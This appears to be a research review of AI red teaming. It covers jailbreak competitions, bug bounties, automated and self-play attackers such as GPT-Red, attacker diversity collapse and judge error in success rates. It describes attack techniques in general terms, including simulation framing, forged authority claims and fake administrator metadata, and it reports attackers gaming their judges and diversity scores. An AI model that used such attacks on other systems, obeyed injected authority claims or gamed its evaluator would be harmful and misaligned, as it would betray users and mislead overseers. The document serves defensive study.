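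One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation and the attacker's text as the simulation's control panel, shows how much wording can matter. It worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, although strategies based on simulation or fiction succeeded in only 3.7% of attempts overall. It relies on scenario framing, which is missing from the four agent benchmarks discussed in the previous section.

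To find such templates, the researchers converted each successful attack in a curated collection into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They linked attacks whose numbers were very similar and found five linked groups that spanned at least three scenarios. The simulation group contained 63 nearly identical attacks, all by one participant. Three other groups also had a single author each. Only the fifth group came from several people, and its attacks put harmless material, such as a job application, before the malicious request. The fingerprint check had counted the 63 attacks as 63 findings, although a developer would probably regard them as one problem.

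The collection held 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each pairing of model and scenario. The researchers tried every attack on every model. The 44 attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that broke Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Organisers who want to find widespread weaknesses therefore have reason to pay more for attacks that break strong models, although 44 attacks are a small sample.

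Many attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the model each had originally broken. The competition had tested each attempt once, so its successes include some attacks that work only occasionally.

For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Participants showed no sign of running out of successful attacks, even against the strongest models, but they could keep adding successes by reusing what already worked. For Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, successes increased sharply at about the time participants discovered the widely transferable templates. Discovery curves need to be based on distinct findings because the number of successes could keep growing even if the number of different weaknesses levelled off.

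OpenAI has since run its trained attacker GPT‑Red on the scenarios. Gray Swan published the testing software but only 95 of the attacks. Those 95 had all worked on Qwen and failed on every closed-source model. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and the UK and US government institutes received the full dataset.

### Bounties as contracts

A competition usually ends on a fixed date, whereas a bounty is a standing offer with contract-like terms. These terms specify which systems and failures are in scope, what a hunter has to prove, how much the hunter earns, and what can be disclosed to others. The owner of the email assistant might offer $1,000 to the first person who gets the current version to forward a private message in at least five of ten trials, and ask that person not to disclose the attack until the flaw is fixed. A hunter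 with an attack that works one time in ten would earn nothing, even if it affected every customer.

Some bounties are short enough to resemble competitions. Anthropic ran one from February 3 to 10, 2025, on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to test its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block harmful questions and answers. HackerOne, which hosts bounties for other organisations and partnered with Anthropic on this one, reports the results in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. To pass each of eight levels, participants had to get the model to answer a question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first person to pass all eight with different jailbreaks would receive $10,000, and the first to pass them all with a universal jailbreak, a single input that works on every level, would receive $20,000.

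The 339 participants had more than 300,000 interactions with the model. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000, $25,000 more than the two announced prizes combined. One team used a universal jailbreak, another used a borderline-universal one, and two used several separate jailbreaks. A developer would want to distinguish these results because someone with a universal jailbreak can ask new questions without finding a new attack each time. Successful techniques included encoding the request, role-play and replacing suspicious words with harmless ones.

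Few other companies were paying for universal jailbreaks at the time. In a mid-2025 comparison of seven companies, the Future of Life Institute listed such a bounty only at Anthropic. Google accepted reports of some attacks on its AI products but excluded jailbreaks, and Meta accepted only reports of privacy and security problems. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) followed in July, with ten biology and chemistry questions for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten questions answered using several prompts.

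The terms have changed twice since then. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, cut the challenge from ten questions to five and listed no fixed prize for using several prompts. The shorter challenge is easier to complete. A prompt with an independent 80% chance of getting each answer would get all five on a single pass 33% of the time, but all ten only 11%. On July 9, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent but private and raised the reward to $50,000. The programme covers GPT‑5.6 and later models, and GPT‑5.5 stayed in scope only until July 27. Applicants need OpenAI's approval and must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

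OpenAI (2026) opened a separate programme for harm caused by its products, the Safety Bug Bounty, to the public on March 25. It covers harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around account restrictions, but not ordinary jailbreaks. Anyone reporting that an outsider's text can take over someone's agent must show that the attack works at least half the time. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, OpenAI can pay up to $7,500, at its discretion, for reports of severe, consistently reproducible problems that include clear steps for fixing them.

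| Programme | Scope | What earns the main reward | Highest stated reward | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's challenge, February 2025 | Demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Answers to all eight questions | $20,000 | Totals, awards and general techniques |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, from March 2026 | Harmful agent actions, proprietary information, account controls | A reproducible problem that could cause real harm | $7,500 | Number of rewards and average payment |
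| OpenAI's biology bounty, terms of July 2026 | GPT‑5.6 and later models | One jailbreak that defeats the whole challenge | $50,000 | Terms only; participants sign a non-disclosure agreement |

OpenAI's announcements of the biology bounties give no results, and the safety overview of GPT‑6 Astra mentions external jailbreak testing but not whether anyone claimed a reward.

### Few rewards and unclear rules

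*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in mid-2026, supports paying people to find safety problems but argues that existing bounties are too narrow. According to the essay, OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded only six reports, and its average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. OpenAI did not publish which reports it had accepted or rejected, or why, so bounty hunters could not tell what was worth looking for.

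Part of this criticism depends on a wrong date. The essay says the programme began in July 2025, which would mean it took almost a year to give six rewards. OpenAI's announcement gives March 2026, so the six rewards came in about three months. The July date may come from the first biology bounty, which opened that month. The count of six is plausible, as the news site DIGIT reported two rewards, averaging $500, within days of the launch. If both sources are right, later payments were smaller.

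Even with the correct date, the safety programme paid out much less often than OpenAI's older bounty for security flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reported 409 rewarded security flaws between April 2023 and March 2026, or nearly twelve a month, compared with about two a month for the safety programme. The comparison is rough because the security programme was already established and had a different scope.

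The essay also objects to the rule that an attack must work at least half the time. It applies the rule more widely than OpenAI's announcement, which gives the figure only for attacks in which an outsider's text takes over an agent. The objection is a good one for those attacks, because an injection that works 5% of the time would still compromise about fifty of a thousand mailboxes. Many of the Arena's successful attacks failed when repeated, so some would probably not qualify. The rule is also harder to apply than it looks. If OpenAI required at least five successes in ten trials, an attack that works half the time would pass only 62% of the time, while one that works 30% of the time would pass 15% of the time.

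The essay drew no comments on the forum, but OpenAI had explained its caution three years earlier, when it launched its first bounty in 2023. It said that safety problems in models did not suit a bug bounty because investigating them takes extensive specialist research, as TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reported. Programmers can often fix a software bug in one place, but a jailbreak may reflect something the model learned throughout its training, so blocking one wording can leave hundreds of others that still work. This is a reasonable argument for limiting the bounty's scope, but it does not explain why OpenAI could not publish examples of accepted and rejected reports.

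Secrecy is common in software bounties too. *Making Markets for Information Security* (2022) examined 124,172 reports from the public part of HackerOne and found that companies had disclosed only about 9% of the vulnerabilities. About 19% of the reports had led to a visible payment. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, finds that many AI companies lack even a clearly defined way to receive reports.

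### What an unclaimed bounty means

The essay's author thinks the most likely reason for the small number of rewards is that OpenAI's products were already fairly robust. Other explanations fit equally well. Few people may have known about the programme, or OpenAI may have interpreted its rules strictly to save money. Bounty hunters may also have found problems that were out of scope, or preferred to keep or sell what they found.

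Outsiders can learn very little from an unclaimed reward unless they know how many people tried. Suppose the email assistant has either no serious flaw or one that a competent hunter has a 10% chance of finding, and the owner initially considers both equally likely. The probability of a flaw drops from 50% to 42% if three hunters search independently and find nothing, and to about 1.5% if forty do.

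Forty hunters may also provide less evidence than this calculation suggests. If they all begin with the same well-known techniques, their failed attempts are not independent, and the last thirty may add little to the first ten. An unclaimed bounty may also reflect the size of the reward more than the robustness of the model. A hunter who expects to spend a month on a biology challenge, with a 5% chance of winning $50,000, has expected earnings of $2,500, and many experts could earn more elsewhere.

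A competition's results are much less ambiguous when it records failed attempts. Anthropic could compare its number of winning teams, four, with the 339 participants and 300,000 interactions, and it could have learned something even if nobody had won. Companies with private bounties could publish similar figures, such as the number of approved participants, the hours they spent and their partial successes, without revealing any attack.

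### More hunters or more effort

A company with a limited budget can try to attract more bounty hunters or pay for more work from the best ones. Software bounties offer some evidence about both approaches.

Recruiting more hunters seems to help a bounty programme find more bugs. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*. The number of bugs grew approximately as the number of hunters raised to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many bugs. But individual hunters soon had less reason to continue, because their chance of finding another bug in the same programme fell faster than the rewards rose. The researchers estimated that a hunter's expected payoff at the tenth bug was about 35% of that at the first, and that moving to a different programme paid better.

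Maillart and colleagues explain this by each hunter's skills and habits. A hunter finds the bugs that suit those skills and then has trouble finding more, while a newcomer with a different background notices others. They advise companies to recruit newcomers instead of concentrating on people who have already done well. Their data support this advice less firmly than a reader might conclude from the exponent. The data consist of rewards paid, so they appear to leave out people who searched and found nothing. Because every hunter counted found at least one bug, the number of bugs would rise with the number of hunters for that reason alone. Popular companies may also attract more hunters and have more software to search.

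A larger crowd can also discourage its members. In the economic model of *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), each hunter puts in less effort as more people look for the same kind of flaw, because each is less likely to find it first. OpenAI's April terms for the biology bounty had this weakness because they promised the full reward only for the first universal jailbreak. If ten equally able hunters competed for a $50,000 prize, each could expect at most $5,000 on average. With a hundred, that falls to $500, which is too little for weeks of work.

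Higher pay can attract the right people to a bounty programme, even if it does not attract many. In July 2024, Google raised its highest security rewards by up to 200%. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the six months after the change with the eighteen months before it. Google received about thirteen more bugs a month, an increase of 37%, although statistical tests did not firmly establish that the rewards caused this rise. The increase in high-value bugs was clearer. Experienced hunters turned to more serious problems, and the programme attracted a few very productive newcomers, but the total number of newcomers did not rise.

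Wang and colleagues had better evidence of cause than Maillart and colleagues because they observed one Google programme before and after its rewards changed, and compared it with two others whose rewards stayed the same. But Google was already famous among hunters, and a little-known company might gain more by advertising its programme than by tripling its rewards.

OpenAI's latest changes to its security bounty follow both kinds of advice. Pogorelec (2026) reported in November, in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, that typical rewards for medium to critical findings had more than quadrupled. Short campaigns will offer extra money for testing new features. Maillart and colleagues recommended something similar because hunters find most bugs soon after a launch. A new loyalty scheme pays regular contributors more, whereas Maillart and colleagues would spend the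 money on finding new ones.

More hunters also mean more reports to read. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023) notes that invalid and duplicate reports waste effort, and at Google most reports lead to no confirmed bug. The burden could be heavier for AI models because duplicates are harder to identify. Google treats two reports as duplicates if they have the same underlying cause, which engineers can usually trace in the code. Nobody can yet do this for most jailbreaks, so a company may pay repeatedly for one weakness or reject a new attack because it resembles an old one.

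The results from software may transfer only partly. One Arena participant produced dozens of successes by adapting a single template, so there is no obvious limit on successes per person, although the number of ideas per person may well be limited, as Maillart and colleagues found for bugs. A company that wants unfamiliar attacks would probably gain more from recruiting new people, while one that wants a difficult attack on a well-defended model should pay enough for an expert to spend weeks on it.

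### What contributors know about harm

One argument for a large crowd is the range of experience it brings. Singh and colleagues argue that evaluations should begin with the harm people encounter in daily life. Someone who depends on a screen reader, or who speaks a dialect that software often misreads, will know of failures that a security expert might never think to test. Singh and colleagues also see a benefit in itself in public events teaching visitors how these systems fail.

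Some bounties have tried to collect this kind of knowledge. *FLARE-AI* gives two early examples: Twitter's 2021 bounty for bias in its photo-cropping program, and Queer in AI's bounty for biases against queer people. Both covered harms that are difficult to describe as security flaws.

The best-measured evidence is about how people judge text. In the STAR exercise described earlier, annotators from the group under attack found violations of the hate-speech rule more often than other annotators. This shows that people with relevant experience can judge the same text differently. It doesn't show that they would write better attacks. A fair test of that would give experts and affected people the same model, instructions and time.

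Opening a competition to everyone does not guarantee varied contributions. Wang and colleagues report that Google paid 632 bounty hunters from 68 countries in 2023, but people's nationalities are little indication of what harms they have experienced. Dziemian and colleagues labelled fewer than 1% of attempts in the Arena as switching languages or using one other than English. The scenarios gave participants little reason to try other languages, since success depended on a particular tool call or change to a file.

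Current AI bounties are also poorly suited to harms that build up gradually. When a report falls outside the listed categories, OpenAI's safety programme asks for a direct path to harm and specific steps to fix it. A report that an assistant leaked a private message could meet those conditions. Someone who noticed that the same assistant consistently wrote colder replies to customers with foreign names would have a harder time, because proving the pattern takes many replies and fixing it takes more than one change. To learn about such failures, an organiser would have to invite the people affected, accept a collection of examples as evidence and pay for the time spent gathering them.

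## Automated search and why it narrows

In automated search, a program does the contestant's job. It proposes an attack and runs it on the target, a judge scores the result, and the program uses the score to choose its next attack. For the email assistant, one pass might involve writing a newsletter, letting the assistant read it, checking the log of sent mail for a private message, and rewriting the newsletter. A program can repeat this thousands of times in a night. It also tends to return to attacks that have already worked, so its later successes may differ very little from its earlier ones.

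### Prompting, training and filling a grid

The simplest kind of search uses a language model instructed to attack, with no further training. The model reads the target's response, revises its attack and tries again. In its paper on GPT‑Red, OpenAI measured how much revising helps. An attacking model tried to make a GPT‑5-series target break an instruction from its developer. It made either independent attempts or the same number in sequence, seeing each result before the next attempt. The sequential attacker succeeded on more tasks, especially when it had many attempts.

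Programs differ in how much information the attacker gets about the target. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an automated attack that uses only the text the target generates. GPT‑Red often also gets the probability the target assigned to each word, which can show that a failed attack nearly worked.

A prompted attacker loses what it learned when the conversation ends. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to adjust the model itself, so that it writes more attacks like the successful ones and fewer like the failures. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small open model to attack GPT‑4.1. Training raised its success rate on the HarmBench requests from 33% to about 80% with a single message per attack, and from 60% to 91% with up to five messages. The training mattered more than the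 absence of refusals. A version of GPT‑4o that had lost its refusals, but had not been trained as an attacker, succeeded only about 12% of the time with several messages.

Training also reinforces cheating that the judge doesn't catch. In longer conversations, attackers often answered the harmful request themselves instead of getting the target to do it. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore gave no credit for quality to messages that showed signs of this, such as code blocks or numbered lists.

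Quality-diversity search keeps a collection of attacks. Its usual algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the possible attacks into the cells of a grid and stores the best attack in each cell. Rainbow Teaming, which Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues published in 2024, used a grid with harms on one axis and attack styles on the other. The program takes a stored attack and has a language model rewrite it for another cell. A judge then compares the new version with the attack already in that cell, and the program keeps the better one. A strong role-play attack can therefore replace only a weaker role-play attack on the same harm, not an attack in another style.

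The approach is still in use. In *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs*, Mitra (2026) ran it on four generations of Google's Gemma models and found that newer generations were not always safer. Attacks on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 succeeded an average of 68.7% of the time over three runs.

### How GPT‑Red trains

GPT‑Red learned by self-play, in which an attacker and its defenders train at the same time. OpenAI started from GPT‑5.5 and used roughly as much computing power as it does for reinforcement learning on its recent production models.

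Each round starts with an ordinary task for one of the defenders, such as answering a question from the user's inbox. The training program selects a place where the attacker, GPT‑Red, may write, usually the text returned by a single tool. It also gives GPT‑Red a goal, such as getting the defender to send a secret key to an outside address. GPT‑Red typically sees the user's latest message and the original text in that place, and can test drafts on the defender a limited number of times before submitting a final attack. The program then discards the drafts, inserts the final attack and lets the defender continue the task.

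GPT‑Red earns a reward if the attack is valid and achieves its goal. The defender earns a reward for ignoring the injected instruction and completing the user's task. If it didn't have to complete the task, the defender could avoid every attack by refusing to open any email. For jailbreaks, a rubric measures how close the response comes to the most harmful answer possible. GPT‑Red trains to raise this score, and the defender trains to lower it.

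An attacker could win many rounds in ways no real attacker could, such as by rewriting the user's own instructions. Programs and language models therefore check each attack, and an invalid one earns no reward even if it works. Some checks require the text to match the tool's normal output format or stay under a length limit. If GPT‑Red replaces a document with an image, the image must preserve the facts the user's task requires. In jailbreak training, the checks reject prompts that already contain the harmful material and merely ask for a translation, since the answer would give the user no new information.

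OpenAI studied how the attacker and defender develop in smaller controlled runs. The attacker found an approach, the defender learned to resist it, the success rate dipped, and the attacker moved on to another. The attacker began with crude commands to ignore earlier instructions and later produced more elaborate attacks. Later versions of the attacker also did better against almost every version of the defender, including old ones, so the attacker had not lost its earlier skills while adapting to the latest defender.

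The finished model can run the same loop on systems it never trained on. OpenAI gave GPT‑Red a description and a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. GPT‑Red tried many messages in the simulation, then sent the real agent a message whose fake metadata made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to fifty cents.

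### One defender or many

OpenAI's first self-play runs used only one defender, and the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Training an attacker against a defender that did not learn also made collapse more likely, and produced attackers that were good against that defender but worse against others.

OpenAI addressed this by training the attacker against many defenders that resist different attacks. Suppose one version of the email assistant ignores claims of authority but trusts forged system tags, while another does the reverse. An attacker that always claims authority will fail against the first version, but one that learns to probe each version and exploit its weakness can break both.

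OpenAI tested whether GPT‑Red had learned this by training an early version against nine models that were no longer being trained, then trying the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that GPT‑Red had fitted at least some of them to their targets. This result supports OpenAI's explanation but doesn't show how much the extra defenders helped. OpenAI gives no diversity score for the single-defender runs, and it bases its statement that the finished GPT‑Red produces varied attacks on reading them. An attacker trained against nine defenders could also learn one narrow trick for each.

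OpenAI trained GPT‑5.6 on GPT‑Red's attacks but held some out to test whether the model could resist attacks it hadn't trained on. The held-out attacks included the stronger half of one set, several whole datasets and everything involving coding agents. GPT‑5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out group, and 89% in the best case. A model trained on a thousand versions of one attack would probably do worse on this test.

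### Why a reward for success favours one technique

A small difference in success rates is enough to make an attacker narrow its search. Suppose the email assistant's attacker knows two techniques. Claiming authority works 50% of the time, and pretending that the assistant is in a test environment works 40% of the time. At first the attacker uses them equally often, so in a batch of twenty attacks it gets five successes from ten claims of authority and four from ten pretended tests.

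Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, compares each attack with the rest of its batch. Attack *i* gets a reward *r*ᵢ of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / σ

where *r̄* is the batch's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. Here *r̄* is 0.45 and σ is about 0.50, so each success has an advantage of about +1.11 and each failure −0.90. The claims of authority average +0.10 and the pretended tests −0.10. Training therefore makes pretended tests rarer, even though four in ten of them worked. The formula has no term for the fact that they are a different kind of attack.

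The speed of the change depends on the training settings. As a simple model, suppose the attacker uses each technique in proportion to its share of the previous round's successes. The ratio of claims of authority to pretended tests then grows by a factor of 50/40, or 1.25, every round.

| Round | Claims of authority | Pretended tests | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
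| 1 | 55.6% | 44.4% | 45.6% |
| 4 | 70.9% | 29.1% | 47.1% |
| 12 | 93.6% | 6.4% | 49.4% |
| 24 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 50.0% |

The attacker almost stops using one technique and gains only five percentage points of success. If the developer trains the assistant on these attacks, it will learn to resist claims of authority. The attacker's success rate will fall sharply and the assistant will look much safer, although pretended tests may still work 40% of the time.

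### Tracing the loss of diversity

Bullwinkel and colleagues saw something similar. Their attackers converged on a few ways of framing the request, which may have weakened the defender trained alongside them. It failed against 24% of a set of older role-play jailbreaks, compared with 10% for a defender trained from the same base model by a competing method.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, repeated the effect in three training runs with a different defender and measured it. Like the Arena's researchers, Tava compared the meanings of attacks numerically. If *d*_b(*u*) is the average distance between attacks on harmful request *b* after *u* updates of the attacker, then

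diversity retained = Σ_b *d*_b(*u*) / Σ_b *d*_b(0)

A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as those of the untrained attacker, and 0.75 means a quarter of the spread has been lost. The three runs ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the first attack worked rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. Hypothetical framing, such as presenting a request as fiction or a thought experiment, grew from 14% of successful training attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three.

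*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, November 2026) investigated where in the loop the narrowing begins. In every iteration, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and was rewarded only for success. The defender stayed frozen in one arm of the experiment and trained after every second iteration in the other two. In one of those two, the attacker learned at half the rate. The table gives the diversity each arm retained and the share of its attacks that succeeded against the original, untrained defender.

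| Arm | Diversity at iteration 12 | Diversity at iteration 24 | Success at iteration 12 | Success at iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
| Co-trained defender | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
| Co-trained, half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

The attacker lost half its diversity within twelve iterations when the defender was fixed. A defender that kept learning delayed the loss by about six iterations, but by iteration 24 diversity was nearly the same in both arms. This fits OpenAI's report that self-play with a single defender often ended in collapse.

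The gap at iteration twelve probably overstates the benefit of co-training. Each arm ran only once, and Tava's three earlier co-training runs scored 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at that iteration, well below the co-trained arm's 0.891. The frozen and co-trained arms had identical settings for the first two iterations, yet their diversity already differed by 0.16. The frozen arm was still lower than all four co-training runs, so co-training probably delays narrowing to some extent.

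Making the attacker learn at half the rate mostly slowed everything down. When 40% to 50% of its attacks succeeded, the slow attacker had kept 0.75 of its diversity, compared with 0.93 for the ordinary co-trained attacker and 0.68 for the frozen arm. These figures come from one to four measurements per arm, so the ranking could easily change.

Tava's records also show why repetition helped the attackers. For each new attack, Tava found the most similar attack on the same request in the previous iteration. If that earlier attack had succeeded, the new one was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed in iterations 2 to 12, and 10 to 14 points more likely in later iterations. This advantage was about the same in all three arms and did not noticeably shrink after the defender trained. From the first update, successful attacks were also more alike than the batch as a whole, so rewarding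 success pushed the attacker towards a narrower range of attacks.

By the end, 83% to 88% of the co-trained attacker's training attacks began with the same four words. Attacks with that opening worked about 62% of the time, and the others about 52%. As in the two-technique example, training had mostly eliminated attacks that were only slightly less successful.

Other parts of the training explain less of the narrowing. The program updated the attacker on a random sample of at most 512 attacks, but the samples were as varied as the full batches. A few updates were extremely large, but the slow attacker narrowed without any. The attacks also became longer, and longer attacks tend to get higher similarity scores. Correcting for length raised the final diversity to between 0.57 and 0.84, so length accounts for part of the fall.

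Tava concludes that the narrowing appears to come from the reward. That is the most natural reading of the results, but the experiment did not test it directly because none of the arms changed the reward. The judge may have been lenient with the favoured attacks, or this particular defender may have been weak against them. The attacker may also have become better at whatever it practised most, which could have turned an accidental early lead into a real advantage.

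### Paying for novelty

The most direct remedy is to reward attacks for being different. OpenAI said in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that did not work. Its method at the time used GPT‑4T to generate varied goals, then trained a separate attacker to achieve them. The reward combined several judgements of success with a bonus for differing from past attempts. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) presented this method as a way to avoid a trade-off between success and diversity in earlier work.

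The size of the bonus matters. Suppose the attacker of the email assistant earns its usual reward plus *b* times the share of recent attacks that used other techniques. If *p* is the share of claims of authority, the mix stops changing when both techniques pay equally:

0.5 + *b*(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + *bp*, so *p* = 0.5 + 0.05/*b*

With a bonus of 0.2, the attacker settles into using claims of authority in 75% of its attempts and pretended tests in 25%. With a bonus of 0.1 or less, pretended tests still disappear, because the bonus never makes up for their lower success rate. With a very large bonus of 2, the attacker would use a third technique in about 18% of its attempts because few other attacks use it, even though it never works. Giving the bonus only to successful attacks would prevent this, but would also remove any incentive to keep practising a promising technique before its first success.

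Training against several defenders can keep an attacker's methods varied without a bonus, as long as the defenders have different weaknesses. If ten versions of the email assistant all accepted claims of authority, the attacker would still learn to claim authority. The method also takes a lot of compute, because every defender has to run throughout training and, in self-play, be trained as well.

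A fixed grid offers the firmest guarantee against narrowing because it keeps the best attack in each cell. It would keep the best attack that pretends to be a test even if that attack worked far less often than the best one that claims authority. The rows could be the six classes of PIAtlas, for instance, and the columns could be harms. But the guarantee covers only the cells the designers thought of, and the attack in a filled cell may hardly ever work.

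Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest two untried measures that would need fewer resources. One is to vary the attacker's instructions during training. The other is to mix jailbreaks from outside sources into the defender's training, which would protect the defender even if the attacker still produced only a narrow range of attacks.

### How attackers could game a diversity score

An attacker that earns a bonus for diversity may find an easier way to get it than inventing a new technique. Tava's attackers earned no such bonus, so they had no reason to game a diversity score, but their attacks still show which scores would be easy to game.

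A score based on wording would not have shown the narrowing. Tava compared the three-word sequences in attacks on the same request and found almost no overlap at the start. The overlap hardly changed over 24 iterations, even as most attacks came to share an opening and their meanings became more similar, so an attacker rewarded for using different words could paraphrase one trick indefinitely.

Rewarding random word choice has a similar weakness. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two such techniques. One kept the attacker's word choice random but left its dominant strategy unchanged. The other increased diversity slightly and was hard to tune. They conclude that a useful reward would have to measure differences between strategies.

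Distances in meaning are harder to game, but they also depend on things other than strategy. Before any training, Tava's shortest attacks were about a fifth further apart than its longest ones, so an attacker could probably raise its score just by writing less. Adding a different irrelevant anecdote to each attack might also raise the score.

Technique labels can also hide narrowing, though they seem closer to what a red team wants. Two of Tava's runs lost nearly the same amount of diversity by the distance measure, but one ended with its successes spread over four families of techniques and the other with 79% in a single family. In one run, attacks within the same family grew more alike while the mix of families became more balanced, so a grid with one cell per family would have recorded an improvement.

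An attacker can also exploit the labels, because a language model usually assigns them. Adding a sentence of role-play to the start of a claim of authority might be enough to earn the label "role-play" and its bonus. A red team can check for this by deleting the sentence and running the attack again. If the email assistant leaks just as often without it, the attack is still a claim of authority and shouldn't count as a new technique. These tests take extra runs, so a team might use them only on a random sample of the attacks that earned the largest bonuses. It might also keep the results out of the reward so that the attacker can't learn to pass the tests.

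## People and machines compared on success and cost

Published comparisons usually find that automated attackers succeed more often than people against the same targets. How much this matters depends on whether the two success rates measure the same thing and on how much each success cost.

### What makes two success rates comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack achieves a certain kind of goal under stated conditions. Comparing two estimates makes sense only if the probabilities behind them are comparable. In their medical example, no doctor would compare the share of patients alive three years after an old treatment with the share alive two years after a new one, however large the trials were. Red teaming comparisons often have the same flaw because the two sides differ in their goals, number of attempts,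 access to the target, judge, or way of combining results.

Attack goals vary in difficulty, and a model that complies with one has not always failed. The 160 supposedly harmful requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused from another study include a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. They found that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A program that attacked with requests like these would look more successful than people who had to get harder ones answered.

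How results are combined can matter even more. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, describes a public competition that tested 50 agents and reports both a 100% attack success rate and violations in 4% of chats. Both figures can be true if every agent eventually committed a violation. But if a program's success were measured per agent and a crowd's per chat, the program would look 25 times as successful even if the attacks were identical.

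The target model's settings can have a similar effect. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 settings, most of which changed how random the output was. The chance that a single response complied stayed at about 20% except at the highest randomness. The chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose with randomness, because more requests went from no chance of success to a small one. Greater randomness would therefore make the model seem much weaker to an attacker with 49 attempts, though an attacker with one attempt would hardly notice the difference.

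People and programs also differ in ways that no choice of unit corrects for. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open competitions attract beginners and people who submit the same entry repeatedly, so the average participant's results are a poor guide to what a skilled one can do. Automated attackers often make orders of magnitude more attempts. A rate per attempt therefore penalises a crowd for its beginners and a program for its many quick guesses, while a rate per scenario favours whoever tries most. A red team can avoid choosing between these rates by plotting the number of scenarios each side has broken against the hours or money that side has spent.

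### How judge error can reverse a ranking

Comparing people and machines with the same judge can still give a biased result, because the judge may make different errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models that each fail on 50% of attempts, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. On one model, the judge catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of harmless responses, so the measured failure rate is 46%. On the other, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60% and the model looks less safe than the first.

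Errors like these can also put the wrong attacker first. Suppose people and a program both try to make the email assistant reveal private messages, and a language model judges the replies. People truly succeed on 10% of attempts and the program on 8%. The judge catches 90% of real leaks from either side, but it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless replies to people and 6% of the harmless replies to the program. The measured rates are

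people: 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 9.9%

program: 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.06 × 0.92 = 12.7%

The program appears to be the better attacker. Such a difference in false alarms is realistic because some automated methods add strings of meaningless characters to a request, which can make the target produce rambling text that common judges sometimes score as compliance.

The team can correct the rates if it knows the judge's errors. Solving the formula for the true rate α gives

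α = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

which returns 10% for people and 8% for the program. To learn the error rates, the team needs reliable labels for a sample of replies from each side. A single pooled sample would hide the difference that caused the problem.

This kind of reversal has happened with real judges. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges from published papers on identical responses. One attack they tested searches for a string of characters that stops a model from refusing. The first author labeled it successful on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3, which is no real difference. The rates were 4.4% and 1.9% with one widely used classifier, which made Llama 2 look weaker, but 3.5% and 7.7% with OpenAI's moderation tool, which made Llama 3 look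 weaker.

The two judges made different errors. The classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes against Llama 3, mostly fake news and fake reviews. The moderation tool reads only the response, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The measured success rate also depends on the cutoff. With a judge that scored harm from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes and 1.3% when only 5s did.

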